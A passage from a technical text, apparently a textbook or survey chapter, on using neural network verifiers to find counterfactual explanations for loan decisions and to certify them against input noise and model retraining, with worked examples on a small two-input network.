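Many verifiers treat all inputs as continuous, so categorical features need extra handling. The simplest solution is to run one query for each category, but several such features require a query for every combination of categories. Three features with five categories each need 125 queries. Alternatively, the user can add the bool gadget from the NP-hardness proof to the network and require it to output 0, which it does only if its input is exactly 0 or 1. This needs two more neurons per category, which can make the query harder to solve.

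Extra constraints can also produce several different counterfactuals, so that the applicant can choose. Karimi and colleagues describe a borrower, John, whom a logistic regression model expected to default. His latest bill was $370 and his latest payment was $40. MACE found that the model would have changed its prediction if he had paid $1,448 with almost the same bill, or $1,241 with a bill of zero. With a graduate degree and a bill of zero, a payment of $390 would have been enough. After finding each counterfactual, MACE adds a constraint that the next must differ from all earlier ones. Mohammadi and colleagues instead require a minimum distance between the counterfactuals, which prevents near-duplicates.

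### Proving that no counterfactual exists

Suppose the loan applicant can change x2 but not x1. With x1 fixed at 0.3, the output is

y = ReLU(x2 − 0.7) + ReLU(0.3 − x2) − 0.5.

Its maximum is −0.2, at x2 = 0 and x2 = 1. The query is therefore unsat over the whole range of x2, which proves that changing x2 alone will not get her the loan.

A failed gradient search does not show that no counterfactual exists. Such a search typically minimises a weighted sum of the output's distance from the desired classification and the candidate's distance from the factual input. Since the gradient of y is zero at (0.3, 0.6), a search that starts there makes no progress whether x1 is fixed, in which case no counterfactual exists, or x2 is fixed, in which case (0.75, 0.6) is a counterfactual.

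Random starting points would help in this example, but they don't remove the problem. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that gradient methods can miss counterfactuals that exist or return ones that change the input far more than necessary.

*Towards Robust Contrastive Explanations for Human-Neural Multi-Agent Systems* (Leofante and Lomuscio, 2023) shows that deciding whether a counterfactual exists is NP-complete and that any complete verifier can do it. Leofante and Lomuscio ran the existing verifiers Venus and VeriNet, unmodified, on a credit-scoring network and allowed changes only to features that a person can influence.

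An unsat answer covers only the changes the query allows. If the bank wrongly lists a feature as immutable, the verifier may prove that no counterfactual exists even though the applicant could get the loan by changing that feature.

### Results on credit and bail data

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on Adult, on a dataset about credit defaults, and on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants awaiting trial. Their neural networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons each. For each network, they used Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, to explain 500 negative decisions. MACE found a counterfactual in every case.

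The only alternative tested on neural networks was to look up the nearest person in the dataset who received the other decision. Measured by L1 distance, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 93% closer than this on Adult and 96% closer on the credit data, but only 3% closer on COMPAS. COMPAS describes people by just five features, so the dataset probably contains a close match for most of them. But MACE's average time per explanation ranged from about a minute to more than 12 hours, whereas the lookup took less than seven seconds.

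Mohammadi and colleagues made the search much faster by replacing the SMT solver with mixed-integer programming. On networks of the same size, their method, MIP-OBJ, was faster than the gradient method DiCE and found closer counterfactuals. It also found one for everybody, while DiCE failed for two of the 500 people in the Adult dataset. DiCE scaled better to larger networks, though its counterfactuals were much further away.

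In theory the exact methods always find a counterfactual if one exists, but rounding in the solver can make them fail. On COMPAS networks of increasing depth, the exact methods MIP-OBJ and MIP-EXP succeeded in 99.1% and 93.7% of cases, and DiCE succeeded in 96.4%. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the exact methods' failures to numerical instability. An exact solver's failure to find a counterfactual therefore does not always prove that none exists.

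Fast heuristics have since improved. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that keeps a set of promising inputs and uses gradients to estimate where the decision changes. The search also tries changing one feature at a time, which can work even where the gradient is zero. Every input it tests respects the restrictions on changes, and it checks each counterfactual on the network before returning it.

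The researchers compared DASH with nine other heuristics in 9,000 cases from four datasets, on networks with 64 neurons per layer and 2 to 32 layers. In 94.6% of cases, DASH found a counterfactual within 5% of the shortest distance any heuristic achieved. The next best method, a gradient attack followed by bisection, did so in 41.1%. DASH's median search time was 0.061 seconds.

An exact solver with a time limit proved which counterfactual was nearest in only 3,448 of the 9,000 cases. DASH came within 1% of the optimum in 82.7% of those 3,448 cases. That rate may overstate its accuracy on the remaining cases, which were probably harder.

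Pal and colleagues acknowledge that DASH cannot prove that a counterfactual is the nearest or that none exists. If a heuristic finds a counterfactual at distance d, a user can then run a verifier at radius 0.99d, and an unsat answer proves that no other counterfactual is more than 1% closer. This takes one query instead of a full bisection, although that query may be hard.

### Is the nearest counterfactual an adversarial example?

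An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. It is usually found by searching for the closest input that the network classifies differently, which is also the definition of the nearest counterfactual. One objection is therefore that a counterfactual may describe a flaw in the network rather than give the applicant useful advice. In *Semantics and explanation* (2020), Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent.

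Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove that standard algorithms for the two purposes can return the same point. They approximate the network's score near the input by a linear function f(x) = w·x + b. With suitable settings, a common gradient method for counterfactuals and an attack called DeepFool then both change the input by

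−f(x)·w/‖w‖²,

which is the shortest straight-line step to the decision boundary. In the loan network, an applicant at (0.5, 0.6) has y = x1 + x2 − 1.5 = −0.4 and w = (1, 1). Both methods add 0.2 to each input and arrive at (0.7, 0.8), where y = 0.

The researchers also measured how far counterfactual methods and attacks agree about which features to change most. On neural networks for Adult and COMPAS, the rank correlation between the gradient-based counterfactual method and two gradient attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. However, to make the comparison fair, they let the counterfactual methods change every feature. This removed the restrictions on actionability, one of the main ways counterfactuals are supposed to differ from attacks.

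Other researchers distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples by their purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that an attack on an image should be imperceptible, whereas a counterfactual should change few features and be something a person can act on. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), Freiesleben replies that purposes can overlap, since an attacker may also want realistic inputs, and proposes two other differences.

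One difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A verifier cannot apply this distinction, because its query contains no information about the correct classification. It can establish that the bank's network accepts (0.6, 0.9), but not whether an applicant with those values would repay the loan.

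The other difference is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the factual input, whereas an attack only needs to be close enough. Freiesleben argues that a more distant input may include changes that have nothing to do with the decision. For example, the loan network also accepts (0.75, 0.7), which suggests that the applicant should raise x2 as well as x1, even though the increase in x2 contributes nothing because both neurons are on at this point and y = 2x1 − 1.5. A search for the nearest counterfactual under L1 removes this increase. Only an exact method can prove that a counterfactual is the nearest, so verifiers have an advantage over heuristics by this standard.

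Freiesleben also explains why the problem is worse for images than for loan applications. Realistic images are a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, so the network is likely to be unreliable on the closest input that it classifies differently. Loan data have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and restricting the changes helps keep the counterfactual realistic. Even so, Karimi and colleagues warn that a very precise search may find that a few dollars in an applicant's account would reverse the decision. They attribute this to the classifier's lack of robustness and consider such a result more useful to the model's developers than to the applicant.

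Another response is to require the counterfactual to be plausible, meaning that it resembles real data. The simplest constraint keeps each feature within the range seen in the training data, but this still allows unrealistic combinations of values. For models made of decision trees, Vidal and Ferry describe a method that adds an isolation forest, a set of random trees that identifies outliers, to the mixed-integer program. The solver then excludes counterfactuals that the forest classifies as outliers.

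*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a plausibility constraint for neural networks based on conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set a threshold, then gives each input a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 98%. CONFEX accepts a counterfactual only if its set contains the desired label and no other. This condition is linear in the network's final scores, so it fits into a mixed-integer program.

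With one threshold for all inputs, this means requiring a margin. In the loan network, the condition might become y ≥ 0.1, which moves the nearest counterfactual from (0.6, 0.9) to (0.65, 0.95). Bilkhoo and colleagues found that such a counterfactual can still lie far from any real data, where a network's high confidence may be unjustified, so they divide the input space into small regions and compute a separate threshold for each from the examples nearby. The local guarantee is approximate, because exact guarantees for each input are impossible without further assumptions.

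Plausibility makes the advice more realistic, but it doesn't formally separate counterfactuals from attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both use a generative model to stay close to real data. They proved that the two methods have the same objective if they use the same generative model and are allowed to change every feature. In experiments on neural networks, the rank correlation between the two methods' changes was at least 0.98.

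## How can a counterfactual be guaranteed against small changes to the input?

The nearest counterfactual for the loan applicant at (0.3, 0.6) is (0.6, 0.9), where the score y is exactly 0. If she reaches 0.6 on the first input but only 0.89 on the second, y is −0.01 and the bank rejects her again. People rarely follow a recommendation exactly, and often they can't. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of an explanation that calls for a salary increase of £5,342.04, which the applicant may be unable to arrange exactly.

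An applicant who does more than the explanation recommends can still be rejected. In *Robust Explainable AI*, Leofante (2023) imagines an applicant who learns that the bank would have lent her £10,000 instead of the £15,000 she wanted. She applies for £9,900 to be safe, and the network rejects her. In an interview with SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, he describes someone who raises their salary by 12,000 instead of the recommended 10,000 and loses the loan because of the shape of the decision boundary.

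In the loan network, for example, an applicant at (0.5, 0.1) only has to raise x1 to 0.6. But if x2 rises to 0.15 in the meantime, her score is 0.6 − 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.05, which is still below the threshold.

A counterfactual is robust to noisy execution if it survives such deviations. Leofante and Lomuscio define this for a network f that outputs 1 for the desired class. A counterfactual x is robust up to magnitude δ if

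f(x') = 1 for every x' with ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ δ.

The definition for semifactuals is the same, except that the original class replaces the desired one. The definition assumes a fixed network, so it offers no protection against retraining.

Because an L∞ ball is a box, a robust counterfactual gives the applicant a separate range for each feature, and any combination of values within those ranges produces the desired outcome. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, give the example of a loan that requires an annual salary between $50,000 and $54,200. Verifiers accept any box, so the ranges can differ in width, and a user who expects income to vary more than the length of the loan can choose a larger δ for income.

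### Worst-case and random noise

The definition requires every point in the box to be valid, however unlikely the applicant is to end up there. Other researchers treat the noise as random and limit the probability of a rejection. According to Maragno and colleagues, a 2022 method by Pawelczyk and colleagues models the noise as a Gaussian distribution around the counterfactual and aims to keep the share of invalid outcomes below a target.

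To see the difference, suppose that each of the loan applicant's inputs lands anywhere within 0.05 of its target with equal probability:

| Target | Distance from (0.3, 0.6) | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.9) | 0.3 | 50% |
| (0.625, 0.925) | 0.325 | 12.5% |
| (0.65, 0.95) | 0.35 | 0 |

An applicant might reasonably prefer the middle option, which takes less effort than the last. But the 12.5% depends on the assumed distribution, and a bank rarely knows how its applicants' efforts will vary. The worst-case guarantee requires only a limit on the size of the deviation, and it is the one a verifier can check.

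### The minimum extra distance

A counterfactual that is robust up to δ lies at least δ farther from the factual input than the nearest counterfactual does. That is, if x^F is the factual input, d is the distance to its nearest counterfactual, and x is a robust counterfactual at distance D, then D ≥ d + δ.

1. D must be greater than δ. Otherwise the box around x would contain x^F, which the network rejects.
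2. Start at x and move a distance δ in a straight line towards x^F. The new point is still within δ of x, so it is a valid counterfactual.
3. The new point is at distance D − δ from x^F. No counterfactual is closer than d, so D − δ ≥ d, which means D ≥ d + δ.

The nearest counterfactual is therefore not robust for any δ above 0, so even an exact search for it returns a counterfactual that an arbitrarily small change to the input can invalidate.

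The proof requires every point on the line to be an allowed input. This still holds when some features are fixed at their current values, but it can fail for a categorical feature, because there may be no valid input between two categories. The bound also holds if the user measures distance in L1 and noise in L∞, since a step that changes some feature by δ shortens the L1 distance by at least δ. For the loan applicant, the nearest counterfactual under L1 is (0.75, 0.6), at distance 0.45. The nearest one robust up to 0.05 is (0.8, 0.6), at distance 0.5.

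The extra distance can be much larger than δ. Suppose a different network has one input and accepts values from 0.40 to 0.42 and from 0.80 upwards. An applicant at 0.3 has a counterfactual only 0.1 away. But with δ = 0.05, she needs an accepted interval at least 0.1 wide, and the first one is too narrow. Her nearest robust counterfactual is 0.85, which is 0.55 away.

### Certifying a given counterfactual

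Checking whether a known counterfactual is robust takes one local-robustness query. The input set is the box around the counterfactual, and the output condition is a rejection. For (0.6, 0.9) and δ = 0.05, the verifier searches [0.55, 0.65] × [0.85, 0.95] for a point where y < 0. The answer is sat. One witness is (0.55, 0.85), where y = −0.1, which shows the applicant a specific way the plan could fail. An unsat answer would have certified the counterfactual.

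Leofante and Lomuscio prove that this certification problem is coNP-complete, whereas deciding whether a counterfactual exists is NP-complete. Certification is in coNP because a single rejected input near the counterfactual is a short proof that it is not robust.

They used Venus and VeriNet as black boxes for certification too. *Robust explanations for human-neural multi-agent systems with formal verification* (Leofante and Lomuscio, 2023) presents two algorithms based on such queries. One identifies non-robust explanations produced by other methods, and the other generates explanations with a certificate.

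Leofante and Lomuscio first studied a credit-scoring network trained on HELOC, a set of real loan applications that the company FICO released for a competition. They tested explanations from the Contrastive Explanation Method, a popular gradient-based search, for several values of δ. The explanations held up when δ was small, but most failed when it was larger. Leofante and Lomuscio find this understandable because the method was never designed for robustness, but they note that its users cannot tell how far they can deviate.

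The second algorithm first asks a verifier for a counterfactual and then looks for the largest δ at which this counterfactual is robust. It can use binary search, because a counterfactual that is robust up to some δ is also robust up to every smaller one. Suppose the verifier has returned (0.7, 0.9) for the loan applicant. This point is 0.4 away from her, so δ must be below 0.4:

| δ | Is there a rejected input in the box? | Largest robust δ |
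|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | sat | below 0.2 |
| 0.1 | sat | below 0.1 |
| 0.05 | unsat | at least 0.05 |
| 0.075 | sat | between 0.05 and 0.075 |
| 0.0625 | sat | between 0.05 and 0.0625 |

The true value is 0.05, at which the lowest score in the box is 0. It is also the distance from (0.7, 0.9) to the nearest input that the network rejects. A mixed-integer solver could therefore find it in one run by searching for the counterfactual's own nearest counterfactual.

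The δ that the algorithm finds applies only to the counterfactual that the verifier returned. The point (0.7, 0.93) is also 0.4 away from the applicant, but it is robust up to 0.065. The point (0.65, 0.95) is as robust as (0.7, 0.9) and is closer to her. In the HELOC study, the counterfactuals had small robust δ's on average. More robust counterfactuals might exist for the same applicants, because the search never moved the counterfactual to improve its δ. Leofante and Lomuscio suggest that regulators and users could keep only the explanations with a large δ. The procedure also certified counterfactuals restricted to actionable changes.

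Their second study used photographs of traffic signs, which vary greatly with weather and lighting. The verifier checked whether the classification would stay the same under changes of contrast and brightness. If the verifier confirmed this, the user could move two sliders to generate semifactuals, such as "the network would still recognise this sign even if the picture were darker." Otherwise, the user got an example of conditions under which the network fails.

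A common model of contrast and brightness changes replaces each pixel value p with αp + β, using the same α and β for the whole image. An ordinary box around the image would describe these changes poorly, because it lets every pixel vary separately. For a fixed image, the new pixel values are linear in α and β, so a user can put this model in front of the network as an extra layer. The query then has two inputs instead of thousands, which suits verifiers that split the input set.

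### Why finding a robust counterfactual takes more than one query

A standard query asks whether some input meets certain conditions. Finding a robust counterfactual means finding an input x such that

N(x + s) ≥ 0 for every offset s with ‖s‖∞ ≤ δ.

The difficulty is that the network must accept every point in a box around x. A query can require it to accept x, or x and a few listed neighbours, but cannot list every point in the box because there are infinitely many. Leofante and Lomuscio prove separate complexity results for existence and certification, but these do not settle how hard the combined problem is. The argument that places existence in NP does not carry over, because it relies on a proof that a computer can check quickly, and checking a proposed robust counterfactual is coNP-complete.

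A user who knows how quickly the score can change can take a shortcut. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. For the loan network and L∞ distance, L is 2, because the absolute values of the two coefficients add up to at most 2 in every on/off pattern. Deviations of up to 0.05 can therefore change y by at most 0.1, so any input with y ≥ 0.1 is robust to them. A standard query can include this condition, and the nearest input that meets it is (0.65, 0.95).

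On larger networks, the shortcut places the counterfactual farther away than necessary, because the exact constant is hard to compute and an overestimate is used instead. The usual estimate multiplies together a measure of the size of each layer's weights. Even for the loan network, this gives 4 instead of 2, so the user would require y ≥ 0.2 and recommend (0.7, 1) to the applicant, at a distance of 0.4 instead of 0.35.

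*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li et al., 2025) tested a network that predicts power flows in a small electricity grid. It compared the exact radius within which the network met its specification with the radius that a Lipschitz estimate guarantees. The exact radius was 3.6 times as large for L∞, 2.2 times for L2 and almost 10 times for L1. A counterfactual can therefore be far more robust than a Lipschitz estimate indicates, and a search that relies on the estimate may reject good candidates or find none.

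### Alternating a search with a check

An exact method can get by with a finite list of offsets if it chooses them well. It alternates between a search for a candidate and a verifier call:

1. **Search.** Find the input x nearest to the factual input such that N(x + s) ≥ 0 for every offset s on the list. At first the list contains only s = 0. If there is no such x, stop, because no robust counterfactual exists.
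2. **Check.** Ask a verifier whether any input within δ of x gives a rejection. If the answer is unsat, return x.
3. **Learn.** If the answer is sat, subtract x from the witness to get a new offset, add it to the list and return to the search.

For the loan applicant and δ = 0.05, the first search returns (0.6, 0.9), and the check fails at (0.55, 0.85). The offset is (−0.05, −0.05). The second search must therefore satisfy two conditions:

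N(x1, x2) ≥ 0 and N(x1 − 0.05, x2 − 0.05) ≥ 0.

If the first neuron is on and the second is off at the shifted point, the second condition becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6. The nearest input that meets it is (0.65, 0.95), at distance 0.35. For the other on/off patterns, the distance is at least 0.4.

The second check covers the box [0.6, 0.7] × [0.9, 1]. In this box the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so y = x1 + x2 − 1.5, which is never below 0.6 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0. The verifier returns unsat, and the loop ends. The distance of 0.35 equals the lower bound of 0.3 + 0.05, so no robust counterfactual can be closer. Since the lowest score in the box is exactly 0, a cautious user would require a score slightly above 0 to allow for rounding errors.

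The bank can now tell the applicant to bring x1 to between 0.6 and 0.7 and x2 to between 0.9 and 1. The fragile counterfactual (0.6, 0.9) is one corner of this region. It is still valid, but it is a poor target because a slight shortfall leads to rejection.

Recording an offset is more effective than recording only the rejected input. If the search only had to stay more than 0.05 away from (0.55, 0.85), it could move x1 from 0.6 to 0.6001 and return almost the same candidate. An offset applies to every new candidate, so it excludes all those that would fail in the same direction.

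Each search solves the problem with fewer conditions, so the distance it finds is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest robust counterfactual. If the search is exact, a candidate that passes the check must therefore be the nearest one. If a faster heuristic supplies the candidates instead, the verifier's certificate is just as valid, but a closer robust counterfactual might exist.

The loop can be built mostly with existing tools. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a query to declare the same network several times, so a verifier can also run the search, using one copy of the network per offset and bisecting on the distance. If the check returns unknown, it provides neither a certificate nor a new offset, and the user has to allow more time or settle for a smaller δ.

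### When the loop terminates

Maragno and colleagues use this loop with mixed-integer programs for both steps. Their second step, which they call the adversarial problem, searches for the offset with the lowest score instead of accepting any rejected input. They cite a theorem by Mutapcic and Boyd that guarantees termination if the inputs are bounded, the score is Lipschitz continuous and the loop ignores violations no larger than a tolerance ε. The score of a ReLU network is always Lipschitz continuous.

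No two candidates can be very close together. Suppose a candidate x fails because N(x + s) is below −ε. Every later candidate x' satisfies N(x' + s) ≥ 0. The two scores differ by more than ε, so x and x' must be more than ε/L apart. A bounded region has room for only a finite number of points spaced this far apart.

The theorem's limit on the number of candidates can be very large. With ε = 0.001 and L = 2, the candidates for the loan network are more than 0.0005 apart, which allows up to four million of them in the unit square. The limit grows exponentially with the number of features. The loan example needed only two candidates, so the limit is a poor guide to actual running times.

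Without Lipschitz continuity, the loop may never end. Maragno and colleagues give an example of a classifier that accepts an input when its second coordinate is at most 1/2. With noise of up to 1, a robust counterfactual must have a second coordinate of at most −1/2. The classifier's score jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary, so all rejected inputs count as equally bad, and the adversarial problem may return any of them. In the example, it returns inputs closer to the boundary each time. The candidates' second coordinate moves from 0 to −1/4, then to −5/16, and approaches −1/3 without reaching −1/2. A small tolerance does not help, because every rejected input scores 0 and misses the classifier's threshold of 0.5 by the same large amount.

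An ordinary verifier may return any witness, so with a continuous score, the violations it finds could shrink towards 0 from round to round without ever disappearing. The user can prevent this with the tolerance, by checking for y < −ε instead of y < 0. The argument above then applies to whichever witness the verifier returns.

The final certificate has a small gap in this case, because some inputs in the box may score between −ε and 0. A user who wants a full guarantee can put the margin into the search instead, requiring y ≥ ε at every listed offset and checking for y < 0. A failed candidate and a later one still differ by more than ε, so the loop terminates, though it may return a counterfactual slightly farther away than necessary.

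### Running times

Maragno and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with 20 factual inputs each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance to the factual input in L1. For L∞ noise with δ = 0.05, their neural networks gave these average times for the completed cases:

| Hidden neurons | Banknotes, 4 features | Diabetes, 8 features | Ionosphere, 34 features |
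|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 s | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 50 | 1.4 s | 1.8 s | 19 s, 1 unfinished |
| 100 | 1.8 s | 5.9 s | 290 s, 10 unfinished |
| three layers of 10 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 230 s, 10 unfinished |

The loop needed few iterations, with averages ranging from 1.0 to 4.9. The average of 1.0 presumably counts only the offsets added after the first search, since the nearest counterfactual can never pass the check.

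The researchers conclude that running time depends mainly on the model's complexity and less on the number of features. This seems to fit their tree-based models better than their neural networks. A network with 100 hidden neurons took about two seconds on the banknote data and often failed to finish on the ionosphere data. One possible cause is that they used the same big-M constant, 100, for every neuron. Tjeng and colleagues' results on digit classifiers suggest that separate bounds for each neuron would make the programs much easier to solve.

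The search takes most of the time. Each new offset adds another copy of the model to the search, with its own binary variables, while the check always involves a single copy. For a model of 100 decision trees, the time per check stayed short and stable, but the time per search grew exponentially with the number of iterations.

A run that reaches the time limit still produces a list of candidates, each with the radius up to which it is robust. The most robust candidate may come before the last one, because the search minimises only distance. As the search adds conditions, distance from the factual input can only increase, but robustness goes up and down. In the ten unfinished cases with three hidden layers, the candidates reached an average radius of 0.039, which may be enough for some purposes. With 100 neurons in one layer, the average was 0.000 to three decimals.

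The researchers also compared their exact method with a gradient-based one by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, which has the same goal but gives no guarantee. They used L2 noise and ten inputs for each of four networks. At δ = 0.1, between 50% and 80% of the gradient-based method's counterfactuals were robust, depending on the network. At δ = 0.2, this fell to between 0% and 40%. The exact method succeeded every time, except that at δ = 0.2 it ran out of time on two of the ten diabetes cases. The percentages are rough because each network was tested on only ten inputs, but the decline at the larger radius is clear on all four networks.

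### Searching for large verified regions

*LEVIS* addresses a related problem with no factual input to stay close to. Chehade and colleagues look for large regions of inputs where a network provably meets its specification, so that engineers know, for example, where they can rely on a controller. In their basic step, they fix a centre and find the nearest input that violates the specification. The distance to this input is the radius of the largest verified ball around the centre. If the centre is a counterfactual and violating the specification means being rejected, this radius is the largest robust δ, which Leofante and Lomuscio find by binary search.

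To speed up this step, the method first solves a version without binary variables, then adds them only for the neurons whose state remains ambiguous. For networks with 894 neurons, this took 1.3 seconds on handwritten digits and 6.0 seconds on small colour photographs, compared with 10.5 and 17.5 seconds for a mixed-integer program that used CROWN's bounds. The result is guaranteed to be exact only if the other neurons keep the states they had in the first solution. If the solver misses the nearest violation, the radius is too large and the ball contains invalid inputs. The reported errors were at most 0.004, but anyone who needs a certificate should confirm the radius with a complete verifier.

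The method has two variants, of which LEVIS-α moves the centre. It finds violations in opposite directions, averages these points to get the new centre, and repeats until the radius settles. The researchers prove that, in a bounded region, the final ball touches the boundary in at least two places. On the power-flow network, its radius was three to nine times those of the two methods they compared it with, one of which was the exact ball around the original centre.

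LEVIS-β collects many balls. It places each new centre just inside the surface of an existing ball and continues in various directions, so the balls cover more and more of the valid region. A bank could build this collection once and look up the nearest centre for each rejected applicant. That centre would have a certified δ, although a closer robust counterfactual might exist between the stored centres.

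The most robust counterfactual can require a much larger change than the applicant needs to make. The largest box that fits inside the accepted part of the loan network's input square has a half-width of 0.125. One such box is centred at (0.875, 0.875), which is 0.575 away from the applicant at (0.3, 0.6). To reach that point, she would have to change her circumstances almost twice as much as for the nearest counterfactual, and she may not need that much tolerance. The candidate-and-check loop lets her choose the tolerance first and then finds the smallest change that provides it.

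## How can a counterfactual be guaranteed against changes to the model?

The applicant may need months to reach the recommended values, and the bank may retrain its network in the meantime. Suppose she reaches (0.65, 0.95), which is robust to input noise of up to 0.05. If retraining has changed the constant at the end of the network from −0.5 to −0.61, her score is −0.01 and the bank rejects her, even though she followed its advice exactly. Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* that the bank could be legally liable in such a case.

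No counterfactual stays valid under every possible change to the model, because the bank could switch to a network that rejects everyone. A guarantee can therefore cover only a specified set of altered models.

### Δ-robustness

One option is to limit how far each parameter can move. A counterfactual is Δ-robust if it stays valid when every weight and bias moves by at most Δ. If θ is the list of the network's parameters and N_θ' is the same network with parameters θ', then x' is Δ-robust if

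N_θ'(x') ≥ 0 for every θ' with ‖θ' − θ‖∞ ≤ Δ.

The loan network has nine parameters: four hidden weights, two hidden biases, two output weights and the final constant. With Δ = 0.02, a weight of 1 can take any value from 0.98 to 1.02, and the final constant any value from −0.52 to −0.48.

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, also define a stricter version, in which every altered network must still reject the factual input (the applicant as she is). They note that many applications do not need this condition. For the applicant at (0.3, 0.6), the highest score at Δ = 0.02 is −0.48, so the stricter condition holds too.

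### Interval networks

An interval network has the same neurons and connections as the original, but each weight and bias is an interval instead of a number. A single input then produces a whole range of scores. At (0.65, 0.95) with Δ = 0.02, the weighted inputs of the two neurons satisfy

z1 ≥ 0.98 × 0.65 + 0.98 × 0.95 − 1.02 = 0.548,

z2 ≤ 1.02 × 0.65 − 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 = −0.248.

The second neuron is off in every altered network, so only the first contributes to the score:

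y ≥ 0.98 × 0.548 − 0.52 = 0.017.

This counterfactual is therefore Δ-robust. The same calculation for two others gives a different result:

| Counterfactual | Score in the original network | Lowest score at Δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.9) | 0 | −0.079 |
| (0.65, 0.95) | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.1 | −0.026 |

The last two have the same score in the original network and tolerate the same input noise, 0.05, but only one of them is Δ-robust. The one at (0.8, 0.6) is not, because both neurons are on there and so more parameters can lower the score. A counterfactual that is robust to input noise may therefore not be robust to model changes. The nearest Δ-robust counterfactual is at about (0.641, 0.941), 0.341 from the applicant instead of 0.3.

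A standard reachability query fixes the weights and searches over inputs, so it cannot express the Δ-robustness check, which searches over weights for a fixed input. In the first layer the difference matters little, because each unknown weight multiplies a known input, but from the second layer on, unknown weights multiply unknown neuron outputs. A ReLU network with fixed weights can compute only piecewise linear functions, so it cannot reproduce those products exactly even if the user turns the weights into extra inputs.

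Jiang and colleagues instead adapt the mixed-integer encoding. Suppose a neuron has output h, receives the values u1, u2, … from the previous layer, and has weights w1, w2, … and bias b. The binary variable a is 1 if the neuron is on, and M is a large constant. The constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≤ M·a,

h ≥ Σᵢ (wᵢ − Δ)uᵢ + b − Δ,

h ≤ Σᵢ (wᵢ + Δ)uᵢ + b + Δ + M(1 − a).

If u is not negative, multiplying it by any weight between w − Δ and w + Δ gives a value between (w − Δ)u and (w + Δ)u. Both limits are linear in u, and they replace the unknown weights in the constraints. ReLU outputs and features on a scale from 0 to 1 are never negative, so they meet the condition on u. The solver then minimises the network's output. If the minimum is at least 0, the counterfactual is Δ-robust.

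For the loan network, interval arithmetic gives the same answer as the solver. This is true of any network with one hidden layer, because each hidden neuron affects the output only through its own weights. In a deeper network, a neuron can raise the output along one path and lower it along another. Interval arithmetic then allows the neuron to have a high value on one path and a low value on the other, while the mixed-integer program gives it a single value.

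The program's range is exact if Δ limits each parameter separately. If the user instead limits, for example, the straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters, the intervals also contain networks outside the allowed set, so the test is still safe but may reject a robust counterfactual.

With more than two classes, Jiang and colleagues compute the lowest score of the desired class and the highest score of every other class, and require the desired class's lowest score to be at least as high as all the others. This can also reject a robust counterfactual, since the lowest and highest scores may come from different altered networks. Minimising the difference between the desired class's score and another class's score in a single optimisation program would avoid the problem.

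### The complexity of the check

An altered network that rejects a counterfactual is a short proof that the counterfactual is not Δ-robust, because anyone can check it by running the counterfactual through that network. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether such a network exists is NP-complete. Certifying Δ-robustness is therefore coNP-complete, like certifying robustness to input noise.

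The full proof is in Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2025), *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*. Like the proofs for reachability, it translates a 3-SAT formula into a network, but the input is now fixed, so the weights encode the true and false values. For each variable, a gadget multiplies the constant 1 by a weight between −Δ and Δ, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the result by a weight of at most 1/Δ. Depending on the first weight, the output can be anything from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A second gadget detects values that are not close to 0 or 1, and the remaining gadgets evaluate the clauses. The weights in these gadgets can also change, so the proof must show that the resulting errors never make a false formula evaluate as true. Choosing Δ below 1/12 is enough to ensure this.

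The network rejects the fixed input only if the weights encode a solution to the formula. The original network must accept the input, or there would be no counterfactual to check. The original weights lie in the middle of their intervals, which makes every variable false. Marzari and colleagues therefore use a version of 3-SAT in which "all false" is never a solution, and show that this version is still NP-complete.

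The proof needs several layers. The interval calculation shows that the check is easy with one hidden layer, although reachability is already NP-hard for such networks.

### RNCE

A certificate helps the applicant only if someone can find a counterfactual that earns one. Robust nearest-neighbour counterfactual explanations (RNCE), a method that Jiang and colleagues introduce together with their interval networks, searches the training data:

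1. Collect the training examples that the network assigns to the desired class.
2. Store them in a k-d tree, a data structure for finding nearby points quickly.
3. Go through the examples in order of distance from the factual input until one passes the Δ-robustness test.
4. Optionally, move from that example towards the factual input in small steps, and return the closest point that still passes.

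The user can also run the robustness test on all examples in the first step. This takes longer at the start but makes each explanation faster to generate, so it saves time overall when many people need explanations.

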